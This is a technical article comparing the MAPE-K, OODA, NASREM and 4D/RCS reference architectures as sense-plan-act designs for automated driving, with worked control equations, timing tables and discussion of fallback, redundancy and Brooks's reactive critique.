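# Reference architectures for automated driving: MAPE-K, OODA, NASREM and 4D/RCS compared as sense-plan-act designs

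## Reference architectures and the driving task

A reference architecture is a reusable template for building one kind of system. It specifies the functions the system needs, the interfaces between them and the rules for arranging them, but leaves the hardware and code to the builder. In automated driving, hardware and software do all the real-time work of driving while they are engaged. Writers on the subject often cite four reference architectures from outside the car industry. MAPE-K comes from the management of computer systems, OODA from military strategy, NASREM from space robotics and 4D/RCS from unmanned army vehicles. How much of each applies to driving on public roads depends on what an architecture specifies and what driving involves.

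### What an architecture fixes

The usual definition of architecture comes from ISO 42010, an international standard on describing architectures. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a KTH Royal Institute of Technology thesis with the truck maker Scania as partner, quotes it as the "fundamental concepts or properties of a system in its environment", embodied in its elements, their relationships and the principles of its design and evolution. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software, systems and enterprise* (2022), replaces "system" with "entity" so that a company can have an architecture too. It also distinguishes the architecture, which is abstract, from the architecture description, which is a document.

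Car makers use a more concrete definition from ISO 26262, their standard for safety under electrical and electronic faults. It treats an architecture as a representation of building blocks, boundaries and interfaces, including the allocation of functions to hardware and software. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) compares the two definitions and adopts this one. For example, the architecture of one 2013 Scania truck is the arrangement of about 1,400 functional elements and about 15,000 communication links between them, together with the principles behind that arrangement. Mohan reproduces a map of these elements and links.

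A reference architecture covers a class of systems rather than a single system. *Evolving Reference Architecture Description* (2022) explains that it is more abstract than the architecture of a single system, and that a builder must instantiate and configure it for the system at hand. *4D/RCS* (2002), by Albus, Huang and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which a "reference model architecture" defines and models every entity, relationship and unit of information involved in the interactions between and within the parts. For example, 4D/RCS requires the same type of control node, with the same internal functions, at every level of the hierarchy. This rule applies to both a scout vehicle and a robot aircraft, but leaves their builders free to choose the processors. A diagram of four boxes in a loop barely meets this definition. Mohan uses the term more loosely, which is why OODA appears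 under the same heading as 4D/RCS.

A functional architecture describes one system by its logical functions and the data that pass between them, leaving out hardware and code. For example, a car's camera may contain a chip that picks out lane markings before any data leave the housing, so a hardware drawing puts that step inside the camera. In the functional architecture in *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017), the camera block delivers raw data and a separate block extracts the features. Designers tend to settle the functional architecture first. In the German research project UNICARagil, software services implement its elements, and the engineers then select hardware to run those services, according to *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

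A functional architecture can also be a reference architecture. Ulbrich and colleagues at TU Braunschweig checked their functional architecture against Stadtpilot, the university's project for automated driving in city traffic, but they offer it as a generic structure that other projects can use, so it is also a reference architecture in the loose sense.

### Sense-plan-act

Most of these designs share an older robotics idea called sense-plan-act. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Perception software turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners into objects with positions and speeds, and uses those to update the world model, the system's internal estimate of its surroundings and itself. The model now contains the cyclist 40 metres ahead, an oncoming van, and the car's own speed and the state of its brakes. A planner uses the model to predict the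 result of each candidate action, such as staying behind or pulling out to pass, then compares the results and picks an action. Actuators then work the steering, brakes and throttle. The sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again.

Sense-plan-act designs assume that the system builds a model of its surroundings before it chooses an action. This delays the car's response. If one pass through the cycle takes 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels a little over four metres before it responds to what its sensors measured. Errors in the model also carry over into its plans, so if a cyclist is missing from the model, the planner doesn't account for the cyclist in any plan it considers.

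Purely reactive robots avoid both drawbacks by acting directly on sensor readings. Albus and colleagues object that such robots don't combine sensor readings over time or use prior knowledge such as maps, and that a world model therefore permits more sophisticated behaviour. This seems clearly right for overtaking, because no single sensor reading contains the van's position six seconds from now. It is much less clear for emergency braking, where a late answer can be worse than a crude one.

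In practice, few designs are purely model-based or purely reactive. Albus and colleagues call 4D/RCS a hybrid, with planning and fast reactive loops at every level. Ulbrich and colleagues include a low-latency shortcut that sends simple features and state variables from perception directly to low-level control, without waiting for a complete model of the scene. "Model first" is therefore better read as a default, and designs differ in how many exceptions they allow and where.

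### Driving at three levels

Research on human drivers has long divided driving into three levels. Ulbrich and colleagues trace this division to Michon (1971) and Donges (1982) and align the layers of their own architecture with it.

| Level | Donges's name | What it settles | Example | In the dynamic driving task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Navigation | Destination and route | Choosing between two familiar routes | No |
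| Tactical | Guidance | Manoeuvres | Passing another car | Yes |
| Operational | Stabilization | Steering and speed | Following the road around a corner | Yes |

The last column uses a term from SAE International, an engineers' association whose document J3016 supplies most of the vocabulary of automated driving. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, available in part as iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes deciding when and where to travel. The standard assigns steering and speed control to the operational level and manoeuvre planning to the tactical level, but it places watching and responding at both. Because perception spans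 two of the three levels, a designer who stacks control loops to match the levels has to decide what perceptual information each loop receives.

Donges's levels are not ordered by difficulty. The psychologist Jens Rasmussen distinguished skilled behaviour that needs no conscious control, behaviour that follows stored rules, and reasoning about something new. Ulbrich and colleagues, following earlier work on drivers, treat this as a separate axis from Donges's levels, which describe what the driver has to do rather than how. A commuter can navigate almost without thought, while a learner on a first lesson has to reason about holding the lane. Designs that keep all their reasoning at the top level fit this poorly, because low-level tasks can also require reasoning.

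### Who drives, and who takes over

The SAE levels measure how much of the driving task a machine has taken over from a person. At level 0 the person does everything. At level 1 the machine handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, while the driver supervises at both levels. From level 3 upward the machine performs the whole dynamic driving task while engaged, and J3016 uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels.

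Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ mostly in what happens when something goes wrong. A level 3 system may ask a person, whom the standard calls the fallback-ready user, to take over. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the person must then respond. A level 4 system must handle the problem itself, within limits on where and when it operates. A level 5 system does the same without those limits.

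Those limits are the operational design domain, the types of road, area, weather and traffic that a feature's designers built it for. The standard's examples differ greatly in size and include dense traffic on a freeway with fully controlled access and a city centre inside a fixed boundary. Leaving the domain is a reason to stop driving, just as a broken sensor is.

A minimal risk condition is a state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Mohan's glossary, taken from an earlier edition of J3016, calls it "a condition", which the 2021 text narrows to "a stable, stopped condition". The newer definition still allows different responses to different failures. A car might stop in its own lane, pull out of traffic first, or drive itself back to the depot. In one of the standard's examples, a level 4 vehicle loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup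 supply to get to safety. The terms are still changing. A draft amendment to the UN's rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

Mohan lists six duties for a system at levels 3 to 5. It controls steering and speed, watches for other road users and hazards, and acts to avoid danger. It also checks that it is still inside its domain, monitors the vehicle's own performance, and tries to reach a minimal risk condition when it meets a situation it can't handle. The first three duties are ordinary driving, and the last three are self-supervision, which engineers didn't have to design into older cars because the human driver did it.

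### What the driver used to catch

The driver also did a lot of unlisted work, such as noticing and responding to a burning smell or a car that pulls to one side. Car makers could rely on this, and ISO 26262 takes it into account as controllability, the ability of the driver or others at risk to act and make a hazardous event less severe. The more controllable the event, the less rigorous the development the standard may require. Without a driver, car makers can no longer count on the driver's contribution to controllability, and Mohan points out that existing parts, such as a braking system, can then inherit stricter requirements than they were designed to meet.

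Less obviously, a car without a human driver also loses the driver's ability to detect problems. In Mohan's example, software may detect a short circuit in the infotainment system at once, but detecting that the short has started a fire takes a well-placed sensor. Makers may also have to add parts that cars never needed before, such as microphones to locate an approaching ambulance. Level 3 only partly helps, because the fallback-ready user need not be watching the road. That user can feel a burst tyre through the seat, as J3016 describes, but can't feel a radar fail, so the system has to detect that failure and ask the user for help.

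Mohan illustrates the scale of the problem with test data from 2017. In California, Waymo's test drivers took over, or the system switched itself off, 0.178 times per 1,000 miles, arguably the best result of any company there. At that rate, the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2016 would have produced about 570 million takeovers. The rate is old, and most takeovers would not otherwise have been crashes, but each time a human was ready to take over, and a driverless car needs something to replace that human. Mohan concludes that no single fault may prevent the system from reaching a minimal risk condition, which requires redundancy across most of its elements.

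The UN's first global rules for automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, require them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). For human drivers, the mean time between injury crashes is about 50,000 vehicle hours, according to US statistics that Mohan cites.

### The four architectures, and where they disagree

IBM introduced MAPE-K in the early 2000s for computer systems that configure and repair themselves. The first four letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and the K stands for the store of knowledge these steps share.

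John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) from the 1970s onward to explain how one side in a conflict gets ahead of the other.

NASA and the US National Bureau of Standards developed NASREM in the late 1980s for robots that would work in space, partly under remote human control. Its full name is the NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture. *Challenges in Architecting Fully Automated Driving* (2019) cites the 1989 edition.

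Albus and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, developed 4D/RCS for the experimental unmanned ground vehicles of the US Army's Demo III programme. They published version 2.0 in 2002. The architecture combines NIST's Real-time Control System with a German method of machine vision for moving vehicles.

Mohan's thesis describes MAPE-K and OODA as generalizations for automated systems of any sort, and NASREM and 4D/RCS as domain-specific. It presents NASREM as a typical sense-plan-act design used in robotics, and 4D/RCS as an example for unmanned ground vehicles. This grouping takes up only a few lines of a literature review, which covers works that were heavily cited or represented a larger group, so it should not be treated as a rigorous classification. The two domain-specific categories also overlap, since 4D/RCS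 has a world model and planners and would fit under both. The distinction between general and domain-specific designs is more useful. A general loop is easy to apply to a car but leaves most of the design open, while a detailed hierarchy settles much more of it, including some parts that were designed for a different kind of vehicle.

How well that trade-off suits a car depends on three disputed questions. One is how many control loops driving needs. OODA and MAPE-K have a single loop in their basic form, while NASREM and 4D/RCS stack several. The three levels of driving suggest that more than one is needed, but not exactly how many.

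Another question is whether, without a driver, fault handling belongs inside each driving function or in a separate part that monitors the driving function and can override it. J3016 comes close to the second option in one case. If a system fails so badly that it cannot reach a minimal risk condition, the standard describes a last-resort stop that is explicitly a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system.

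The last dispute is whether the four templates apply to learned systems. In end-to-end driving, one trained model maps sensor data to a path or directly to the controls, with few or no hand-designed interfaces inside. Such a model may well contain something like a world model, but there is no boundary at which an engineer could inspect it. Because all four templates consist of functions with boundaries, either end-to-end driving falls outside them, or the whole trained model counts as a single function and the template describes only what surrounds it.

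## NASREM: a hierarchy of control levels from space robotics

NASREM began as the control plan for a single robot, NASA's Flight Telerobotic Servicer, a two-armed machine for building and maintaining the Space Station (Lumia and Fiala, *The Flight Telerobotic Servicer*). *NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture (NASREM)* (Albus, McCain and Lumia, 1989) defines standard functions and interfaces for the robot, so that NASA could combine software from many sources and upgrade it piece by piece.

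NASREM is a branch of the Real-time Control System (RCS), which James Albus and others developed at NIST and its predecessor. Albus and Barbera's *RCS* traces the system to a theoretical model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates fine movement. RCS was first used to control robot arms in a laboratory. Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff list machine tools, factories and autonomous vehicles among its later uses. Albus was the first author of both NASREM and 4D/RCS, and headed NIST's Intelligent Systems Division when he published *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (1994).

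NASREM was developed directly from a system that controlled robots, machine tools and parts transport simultaneously in an experimental machine shop. Its top three levels correspond to levels of that factory system, so they deal with jobs, tools and work areas. A private car has little need for NASREM's level that assigns satellites to service bays, but a robotaxi fleet's dispatch system does something similar.

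### Six levels

| Level | Receives | Sends down | Replanning interval | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Mission | A prioritized list of satellites | Work orders for each service bay | 6 min | Over 1 h |
| 5. Service bay | Work on one satellite | Tasks for robots and astronauts | 1 min | Over 10 min |
| 4. Object/task | A task on one object | Elemental moves | 3 s | 30 s |
| 3. Elemental move (E-move) | One movement, such as approaching a grip point | Poses along a collision-free path | 200 ms | 2 s |
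| 2. Primitive | Those poses | A smooth, evenly timed trajectory | 30 ms | 300 ms |
| 1. Servo | Trajectory points | Voltages or currents for motors | 2 ms | 15 ms |

A level's planning horizon should cover one or two of the tasks it is likely to receive, and its replanning interval should be about a tenth of that horizon. A plan usually has two to ten steps, so both times grow roughly tenfold from each level to the one above.

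Albus and colleagues offer these values as an example and note that the real ones depend on the robot arm. A car would need different ones. Braking firmly at 7 m/s², a car takes about two seconds to stop from 50 km/h and about four from 100 km/h. An E-move planner with a two-second horizon therefore couldn't plan a complete stop on a motorway.

### Three columns and a shared memory

Every level has the same three columns. Sensory processing compares sensor measurements with the world model's predictions. World modelling uses the differences to correct its estimate of the world. Task decomposition turns a command from above into commands for the level below.

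Task decomposition starts by splitting the command between subsystems, such as the left arm and the right camera. A planner for each subsystem generates possible sequences of subtasks, the world model predicts and scores their results, and the planner keeps the sequence with the best score. An executor then carries out the plan one subtask at a time:

$$STX(s,t+n) = EX(s)\,[PST(s,t),\ FB(s,t)]$$

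Here $s$ is the subsystem, $PST(s,t)$ is the planned subtask at time $t$, $FB(s,t)$ is the feedback, and $STX$ is the command that the executor $EX$ sends down. The delay $n$ is usually one tick of the system clock. Because the output depends on both the plan and the feedback, every level runs its own closed control loop.

The columns exchange data through a global memory. It holds maps, lists of objects with their properties, and variables that describe the outside world and the control system. Any module can read any variable, but typically only one process writes each variable, which makes accidental corruption less likely. In one possible implementation, the clock ticks every millisecond and the memory doesn't change between ticks, so all modules compute from the same snapshot. The memory could be spread across several locations, including the ground.

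Commands follow much stricter rules than data. Each task decomposition module takes commands from exactly one module above it, so two planners can't send conflicting orders to the same arm. Far more information flows between the columns within a level than between levels.

### A refuelling job, down and up

Albus and colleagues give example commands for each level, several of which belong to a single job. The mission level assigns a satellite to a service bay and orders its refuelling. The service bay level divides the work between robots and astronauts, and assigns one robot to attach a fuelling mechanism. The object/task level divides this task among the robot's arms, cameras, stabilizer and transport system. One arm's part becomes a series of elemental moves: reach for the mechanism, grasp it, and move it to the satellite.

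The E-move level turns each movement into a series of poses that avoid obstacles and awkward joint positions. The primitive level accounts for the arm's inertia and produces a smooth trajectory, with a new point every 16 milliseconds. The servo level converts these points into joint positions and updates the motor signals every millisecond.

A camera image of the satellite's fuel port passes in the opposite direction, up through the levels. The servo level filters the image and sharpens its edges. The primitive level detects edges and corners, and locates them in three dimensions where possible. The E-move level compares them with the features the world model predicted, and derives the surfaces and corners of objects. The object/task level uses these to identify the object and determine its position and orientation. The service bay level relates the port to other objects in the bay, and the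 mission level only compares the refuelling's progress with the schedule.

### The case for NASREM

With this arrangement, no planner has to handle many steps at once. A one-hour plan written directly as servo commands would have 3.6 million steps for each motor. In NASREM, each planner typically works with ten steps or fewer and leaves the detail to the level below. A single step can still be hard to plan, as passing a cyclist might be for an automated car.

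Standard interfaces are another advantage. Each module reads its inputs from known locations in the global memory and writes its outputs to known locations, so engineers can replace it with any module that does the same job. Lumia and Fiala argue that this lets the robot evolve with technology. But much of the detail was still missing in October 1989, when Albus, Lumia and colleagues reported in *NASREM* that NIST was still defining the functional architecture of the two lowest levels.

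The design also lets a person take over at any level. An operator can enter commands just above the servo level by steering an arm with a joystick, above the primitive level by marking a safe path, or above the object/task level by choosing an object and a task to perform on it. The module below reads the command from the same memory location whether a person or a program put it there. Control can also be shared, for example when the operator aims a camera while the robot moves it through space. Handovers happen only at clock ticks or at the end of a subtask, so they don't disrupt work in progress.

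This suits remote assistance for driverless cars well. A remote operator could draw a path around a badly parked lorry and leave the steering to the car, which amounts to entering the hierarchy above the primitive level. It helps less with a level 3 car, because NASREM assumes an attentive operator at a workstation that displays the robot's state, not a fallback-ready user.

Albus and colleagues recommend a separate safety system so that catching every fault doesn't depend on the operator. It would have its own world model and redundant sensors, and would keep the robot out of forbidden positions and states even while a person is in control. The safety system and the control system would also test each other periodically. The safety system would be expensive, since they expect it to be nearly as sophisticated as the control system, and possibly more so.

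### RCS on the road

Few if any developers appear to have built a car to NASREM itself, but its ideas reached road vehicles through RCS. *RCS* (Albus, Juberts and Szabo, 1992) presented a version of the architecture for intelligent vehicles and highways. That year, NIST demonstrated camera-based driving in a HMMWV, a military truck.

In *Ground Vehicle Control at NIST*, Murphy, Juberts and colleagues describe the truck's reference model, whose levels include task, E-move, prim and servo. A task-level command might be to drive to a particular motorway exit. The levels clearly resemble those of NASREM, although the paper doesn't mention it by name.

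A camera on the truck sent images by microwave to a van driving behind. Software in the van looked for edges in a small window around the lane, fitted a quadratic curve to each lane boundary, and calculated the steering angle needed to keep the truck centred. The van then sent the command back by radio. The truck had moved in the meantime, so the software used its navigation sensors to correct the steering target. On a public highway, the truck drove itself for several kilometres at up to 90 km/h. Gaps in the lane markings at intersections prevented longer runs.

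This is impressive for the early 1990s, but lane following used only the prim and servo levels. Following another car required the E-move level, and NIST tested its vision method for this on video it had recorded while a person drove. Obstacle avoidance and route planning needed further work on the upper levels. Murphy and colleagues say that NIST had not fully implemented the reference model. The highway test therefore supports the bottom of the hierarchy well but provides almost no evidence for the part that would choose manoeuvres in traffic.

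### Brooks's objection

Meanwhile, some roboticists had come to doubt sense-plan-act. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that it was the dominant view of robot control among AI researchers in the mid-1980s. Rodney Brooks of MIT challenged this view. His paper *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) concentrates on the brittleness of building a model before acting, although short summaries of his challenge usually say that doing so is slow as well.

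Brooks describes the usual design as a series of stages from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control. The robot can't run until every stage exists, and changing one stage can force changes to its neighbours. Sensor readings also conflict, so they are hard to combine into one reliable model.

The alternative is to build the robot out of complete behaviours. Brooks's lowest layer only keeps the robot from touching things. The next layer makes it wander, and the one above that sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but if it fails to produce a result in time, the lower layer carries on. The layers share no global memory. A small robot built this way wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks says the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly".

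The first edition of NASREM came out the following year. The 1989 edition doesn't cite Brooks, but its timings are good evidence against his objection about speed. For a high-performance arm, the servo level should take less than two milliseconds from sensor reading to motor output, and the primitive level should take less than 32. Neither level has to wait for a new mission plan. Brooks also concedes that most conventional designs contain internal feedback loops, so describing them as one long chain is a simplification.

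The reply is weaker on brittleness. NASREM's fastest loops mostly keep the arm on its path, while the E-move level has to make sure the path is clear. Images take too long to scan for the servo level to use them, and the E-move level is the lowest level that uses them extensively. If the E-move level stalls, the levels below it can keep moving the arm along a path that is no longer safe. In Brooks's robot, by contrast, obstacle avoidance is the one behavior that works without any help from higher layers.

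Albus and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They use "confusion" for the state in which an unexpected event has made a level's plan obsolete and the level has no replacement. Their remedy at the E-move level is to pause or run a prepared recovery routine until a new plan is ready. Pausing is usually safe for a robot arm, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard. A car built this way would need some obstacle detection in its lowest levels, with a prepared response that is safe at speed.

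### A comparison on real hardware

Orebäck and Christensen (2003), in *Evaluation of Architectures for Mobile Robotics*, cite NASREM as an early sense-plan-act design. They say such systems performed poorly because the world was hard to model and sensors were inadequate, and that most researchers had since settled on hybrid designs. These statements summarize earlier work, and their own experiment didn't include NASREM or any other version of RCS.

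They did test Saphira, TeamBots and BERRA. They installed each on the same small robot, which had 16 sonar sensors and six bumpers, and programmed it to travel to named places in an office. The delay from sensor reading to actuator command was 0.6 seconds for Saphira, 0.40 for TeamBots and 0.17 for BERRA. Saphira lost track of the robot's position after about 10 metres, and TeamBots came with no method for finding it. BERRA could carry out navigation requests for hours.

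BERRA's win deserves some caution because Orebäck was one of its lead designers. The delays also matter less than they seem, since the sonar sensors took about half a second to update fully. Orebäck and Christensen point out that they compared implementations rather than architectures. We can't infer from their figures whether a NASREM robot would have been slower, let alone how any of these designs would perform in a car.

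They wanted to know why laboratories didn't share architectures, and when they installed the software, they found that moving an architecture to a new robot was usually a major job. BERRA, for example, needed a major rewrite because several of its processes expected direct access to the hardware, while the new robot allowed only one process to have it. NASREM's standard interfaces address this kind of problem, but only if the makers of sensors and actuators adopt them too.

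## 4D/RCS: layered control and a world model for ground vehicles

4D/RCS adapts RCS to vehicles that have to find their own way across open country. Albus (1997) wrote the first version, *4-D/RCS Version 1.0*, for the US Army's Demo III programme, which had to combine subsystems from many sources. The much broader 2002 version by Albus and colleagues describes eight control levels, from the servos of one vehicle up to a battalion of 160 or more crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Only the lower half of this hierarchy concerns a single vehicle. Albus and colleagues also give engineering guidelines for building the parts, though they don't claim that their way is the only one or the best.

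### One node, two loops

4D/RCS repeats the same node at every level. The node has NASREM's three columns, with task decomposition renamed behaviour generation. NASREM's world model both predicted a plan's result and scored it, but 4D/RCS moves the scoring into a separate process called value judgment. Each node also maintains its own part of a knowledge database, which serves the same function as NASREM's global memory.

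Suppose an unmanned vehicle comes to a fallen tree across a track. Sensory processing groups laser and camera measurements into surfaces and objects, and world modelling adds an obstacle to the knowledge database at a point the map showed as open track. The database holds current images and sensor readings, a short-term list of recent events and objects that need attention, and a long-term store of object types and rules. Behaviour generation then proposes several ways round the tree. World modelling simulates each one, value judgment estimates its cost, risk and benefit, and behaviour generation picks the best and carries it out.

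Alongside this deliberative loop, a faster, reactive loop runs through the same node and skips the simulation and scoring. If the vehicle slides sideways on wet grass as it rounds the tree, sensory processing detects the slide, world modelling corrects the estimated position, and behaviour generation adjusts the steering to return to the existing plan. Because every node has both loops, 4D/RCS has no single boundary between a part that plans and a part that reacts.

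The designer sets the vehicle's priorities through value judgment. Albus and colleagues suggest minimizing jerk or acceleration at the two lowest levels, energy or time at the next two, and risk or exposure to the enemy above that. For route planning, a cost map expresses these priorities as a grid in which each cell has a penalty for crossing it. When contact with the enemy is likely, roads and open ground get high penalties, so the route with the lowest total follows the tree line. When contact is unlikely, roads get low penalties and the same planner uses them. The designer of a car could use the same mechanism to penalize black ice, or the street outside a school when classes let out.

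### Three equations

The node's work rests on three models, which Albus and colleagues give in a general form and in a simpler linear one. The measurement model describes how sensor signals arise:

$$y = H(x, u, \eta) \qquad \text{or, in linear form,} \qquad y = Cx + Du + \eta$$

Here $y$ is the sensor signals, $x$ is the state of the world, $u$ is the control action and $\eta$ is sensor noise. The matrices $C$ and $D$ specify how strongly the signals depend on the state and on the action. The signals depend on the action because the vehicle moves its own sensors. A lane marking shifts across the image both when the car drifts and when the controller turns the camera. Without the $Du$ term, the software would register every turn of the camera as a drift.

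The system model describes how the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, \gamma) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \gamma$$

The dot means rate of change, and $\gamma$ is noise in the system itself. $A$ describes how the system changes without control action, such as a coasting car losing speed, and $B$ describes the effect of the controls. The linear form is an approximation that holds near one operating condition. A car responds to the steering wheel very differently at 30 km/h and 120 km/h, so one pair of matrices won't describe both speeds accurately.

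The control law then computes what to do:

$$u = g(u_{ff}, x_d, x^*) \qquad \text{or} \qquad u = u_{ff} + G(x^* - x_d)$$

$x_d$ is the desired state, which comes from the command, and $x^*$ is the state the world model predicts. $u_{ff}$ is the feedforward action, the planned action if everything goes as expected. $G$ is the feedback gain, which converts the difference between the two states into a correction.

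The sign of $G$ needs care. Suppose a car should climb a gentle hill at 20 m/s, and the engine has to supply 0.3 m/s² of acceleration merely to hold its speed against the slope, so $u_{ff} = 0.3$. The world model predicts a speed of 19 m/s, which makes $x^* - x_d$ equal to −1. With $G = -0.5$ per second,

$$u = 0.3 + (-0.5)(19 - 20) = 0.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Some 0.3 m/s² of this offsets the hill, and the remaining 0.5 m/s² speeds up the car. If the controller repeats the calculation every half second, the shortfall shrinks by a quarter each time, from 1 m/s to 0.75 and then 0.56. With $G = +0.5$ the law would give −0.2 m/s², so the car would slow down and the shortfall would grow by a quarter each time.

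So $G$ must be negative whenever increasing $u$ increases $x$. The published equation is correct on that reading, but it is easy to misuse because Albus and colleagues reverse the subtraction in their law for individual actuators. In the same symbols, that law is $u = u_{ff} + k(x_d - x^*)$, with a positive gain $k$. If an engineer copied a gain from one equation into the other without changing its sign, the feedback would make the error grow instead of correcting it.

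The same example shows why the control law needs both terms. If the hill slows the car by 0.1 m/s² more than the model predicts, the car settles at 19.8 m/s, because feedback supplies the extra 0.1 m/s² only when the car is 0.2 m/s too slow. A larger gain reduces that error, but too large a gain makes the speed unstable. With $G = -5$ and half-second updates, a car that is 1 m/s too slow becomes 1.5 m/s too fast, then 2.25 m/s too slow, and the error keeps growing. Albus and colleagues therefore combine feedback with feedforward, particularly where there is a delay, as there is between turning the steering wheel and the vehicle changing direction. In simple cases the controller can calculate $u_{ff}$ by inverting the system model. Most complex systems have no such inverse, so the controller has to find the action by planning.

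### Five levels, each about ten times slower

The Demo III version of 4D/RCS has five levels:

| Level | Main job | Planning horizon | Replanning interval | Reaction latency | Map range and cell size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | Tactics for several vehicles | 10 min | 1 min | 2 s | 2 km, 30 m |
| Vehicle | Coordinating driving, sensors and radio | 1 min | 5 s | 500 ms | 500 m, 4 m |
| Subsystem | Finding a path around obstacles | 5 s | 500 ms | 200 ms | 50 m, 40 cm |
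| Primitive | Speed, heading and vehicle dynamics | 500 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 5 m, 4 cm |
| Servo | Individual actuators | 50 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms | None |

Reaction latency is the shortest delay through a level's reactive loop. Albus and colleagues describe their timings as illustrative, and some are inconsistent. In one place they give the servo level a replanning interval of 50 ms, which would break their rule that a level should replan within about a tenth of its horizon. They also give the vehicle level a horizon of 50 seconds in some places and a minute in others.

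As in NASREM, the factor of ten arises because each plan has about ten steps. At 10 m/s, the speed Albus and colleagues assume, the vehicle level sets waypoints about 50 metres apart, the subsystem level about 5 metres and the primitive level about 50 centimetres.

Maps follow the same pattern. For Demo III, each map has about 256 by 256 cells, so a planner never has to search more than roughly 65,000. A single map with the range of the vehicle level and the detail of the primitive level would need 625 million. But these map sizes suit only one range of speeds. A car at 30 m/s covers 150 metres during a five-second subsystem-level plan, far beyond the edge of that level's 50-metre map. Albus and colleagues accept that map size may have to vary with speed.

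They also give a formula for the number of levels:

$$N = \log_k (P_H / P_L)$$

$P_H$ and $P_L$ are the planning horizons at the top and bottom, and $k$ is the typical number of steps in a plan. For Demo III, 10 minutes divided by 50 ms is 12,000, and the base-10 logarithm of that is about 4.1. The formula counts the gaps between levels, so adding one gives the correct number of levels, five. The count depends on $k$, so if a planner could handle 100 steps at a time, the same range of horizons would need only three levels. Ten steps per plan is a rule of thumb that keeps the computing load manageable, not a fact about driving.

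4D/RCS assigns perceptual information to control levels according to its distance from the vehicle. Sensory processing has its own hierarchy, in which pixels form edges, edges form surfaces, surfaces form objects and objects form groups, but these levels don't correspond to the control levels. A whole object just in front of the bumper goes on the primitive level's map, while a single pixel near the horizon may go on the vehicle level's. This seems right for a car, because its fastest loops must respond to a child just in front of it but can ignore a bridge a kilometre away.

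NASREM's two lowest levels could continue along a blocked path, a weakness exposed by Brooks's objection. The primitive level's map in 4D/RCS also partly fixes this, by letting the vehicle steer around bumps and ruts within the level's half-second horizon. But the map reaches only 5 metres, and the subsystem level still handles larger obstacles.

### Planners and executors

As in NASREM, behaviour generation divides each task among subordinate units, plans each unit's part and gives it to an executor. It also coordinates the parts, so that the cameras point where the vehicle is about to go.

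Whenever a tentative plan scores better than the best so far, it replaces the old one in a buffer. When time runs out, the executors receive the buffered plan. They therefore get a plan even when the planner is short of time, though that plan may be mediocre.

This works well for paths, because the planner has to search only a two-dimensional map. Choosing and timing a sequence of actions, such as signalling, pulling out and returning to the lane, is much harder, because the number of combinations grows with every variable. Albus and colleagues considered evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning too slow for levels that have to replan more often than every few minutes. Their planners instead pick from a library of recipes that programmers prepared in advance, and if several fit, simulate them.

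The buffer lets planners and executors run at different speeds. While the planner works on the next plan, the executor carries out the current one and compares the predicted state with the current subgoal every control cycle. If the error is close to zero, the executor moves on to the next step. If the error is moderate, it applies the control law. If the error is out of range, it drops the plan and performs a prepared emergency action, such as stopping or taking cover, while the planner looks for a new plan. A problem goes up to the next level only if these responses all fail. At any level, the system may ask a human operator for help.

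Each command also includes the goal after the current one. At the start of a run, the vehicle level plans 50 seconds ahead, up to its current goal 500 metres away. Five seconds later, its horizon lies 50 metres beyond that goal. Knowing the next goal lets the planner continue past that point without guessing, so the vehicle can, for example, take a bend at a speed that suits the road beyond.

Designers have to judge how to divide the work between planner and executor. An executor can respond within one control cycle, but only in ways prepared in advance. A planner can handle a much wider range of changes but takes longer. Albus and colleagues note that a fast enough planner reduces the need for a clever executor, and vice versa.

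### What Dickmanns's 4-D approach added

The "4D" stands for three dimensions of space plus time and comes from the work of Ernst Dickmanns at the Universität der Bundeswehr in Munich. A camera reduces a three-dimensional scene to a flat image, and recovering the scene is hard because many scenes could have produced the same image. Dickmanns avoided most of this problem with software that assumes a scene, calculates the image it would produce, and corrects the scene until that image matches the camera's.

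The process starts with features such as edges and corners. The software uses them to propose an object, say a car, with a typical shape and a model of how cars move. It predicts where the object will be when the camera takes its next image, and projects it into that image to find where its edges should appear. It then measures where they do appear and updates the estimate:

$$x(t|t) = x^*(t|t-1) + K(t)\,\big(y(t) - y^*(t|t-1)\big)$$

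Here $x^*(t|t-1)$ is the state predicted for time $t$ from everything known a step earlier, $y^*(t|t-1)$ is the measurement that this prediction implies, and $y(t)$ is the actual measurement. The factor $K(t)$ converts an error in the image into an error in the world and weights it by the confidence placed in the measurement. This is recursive estimation, and the Kalman filter is its best-known form. The method doesn't need to store old images, because the current estimate already includes the information from them.

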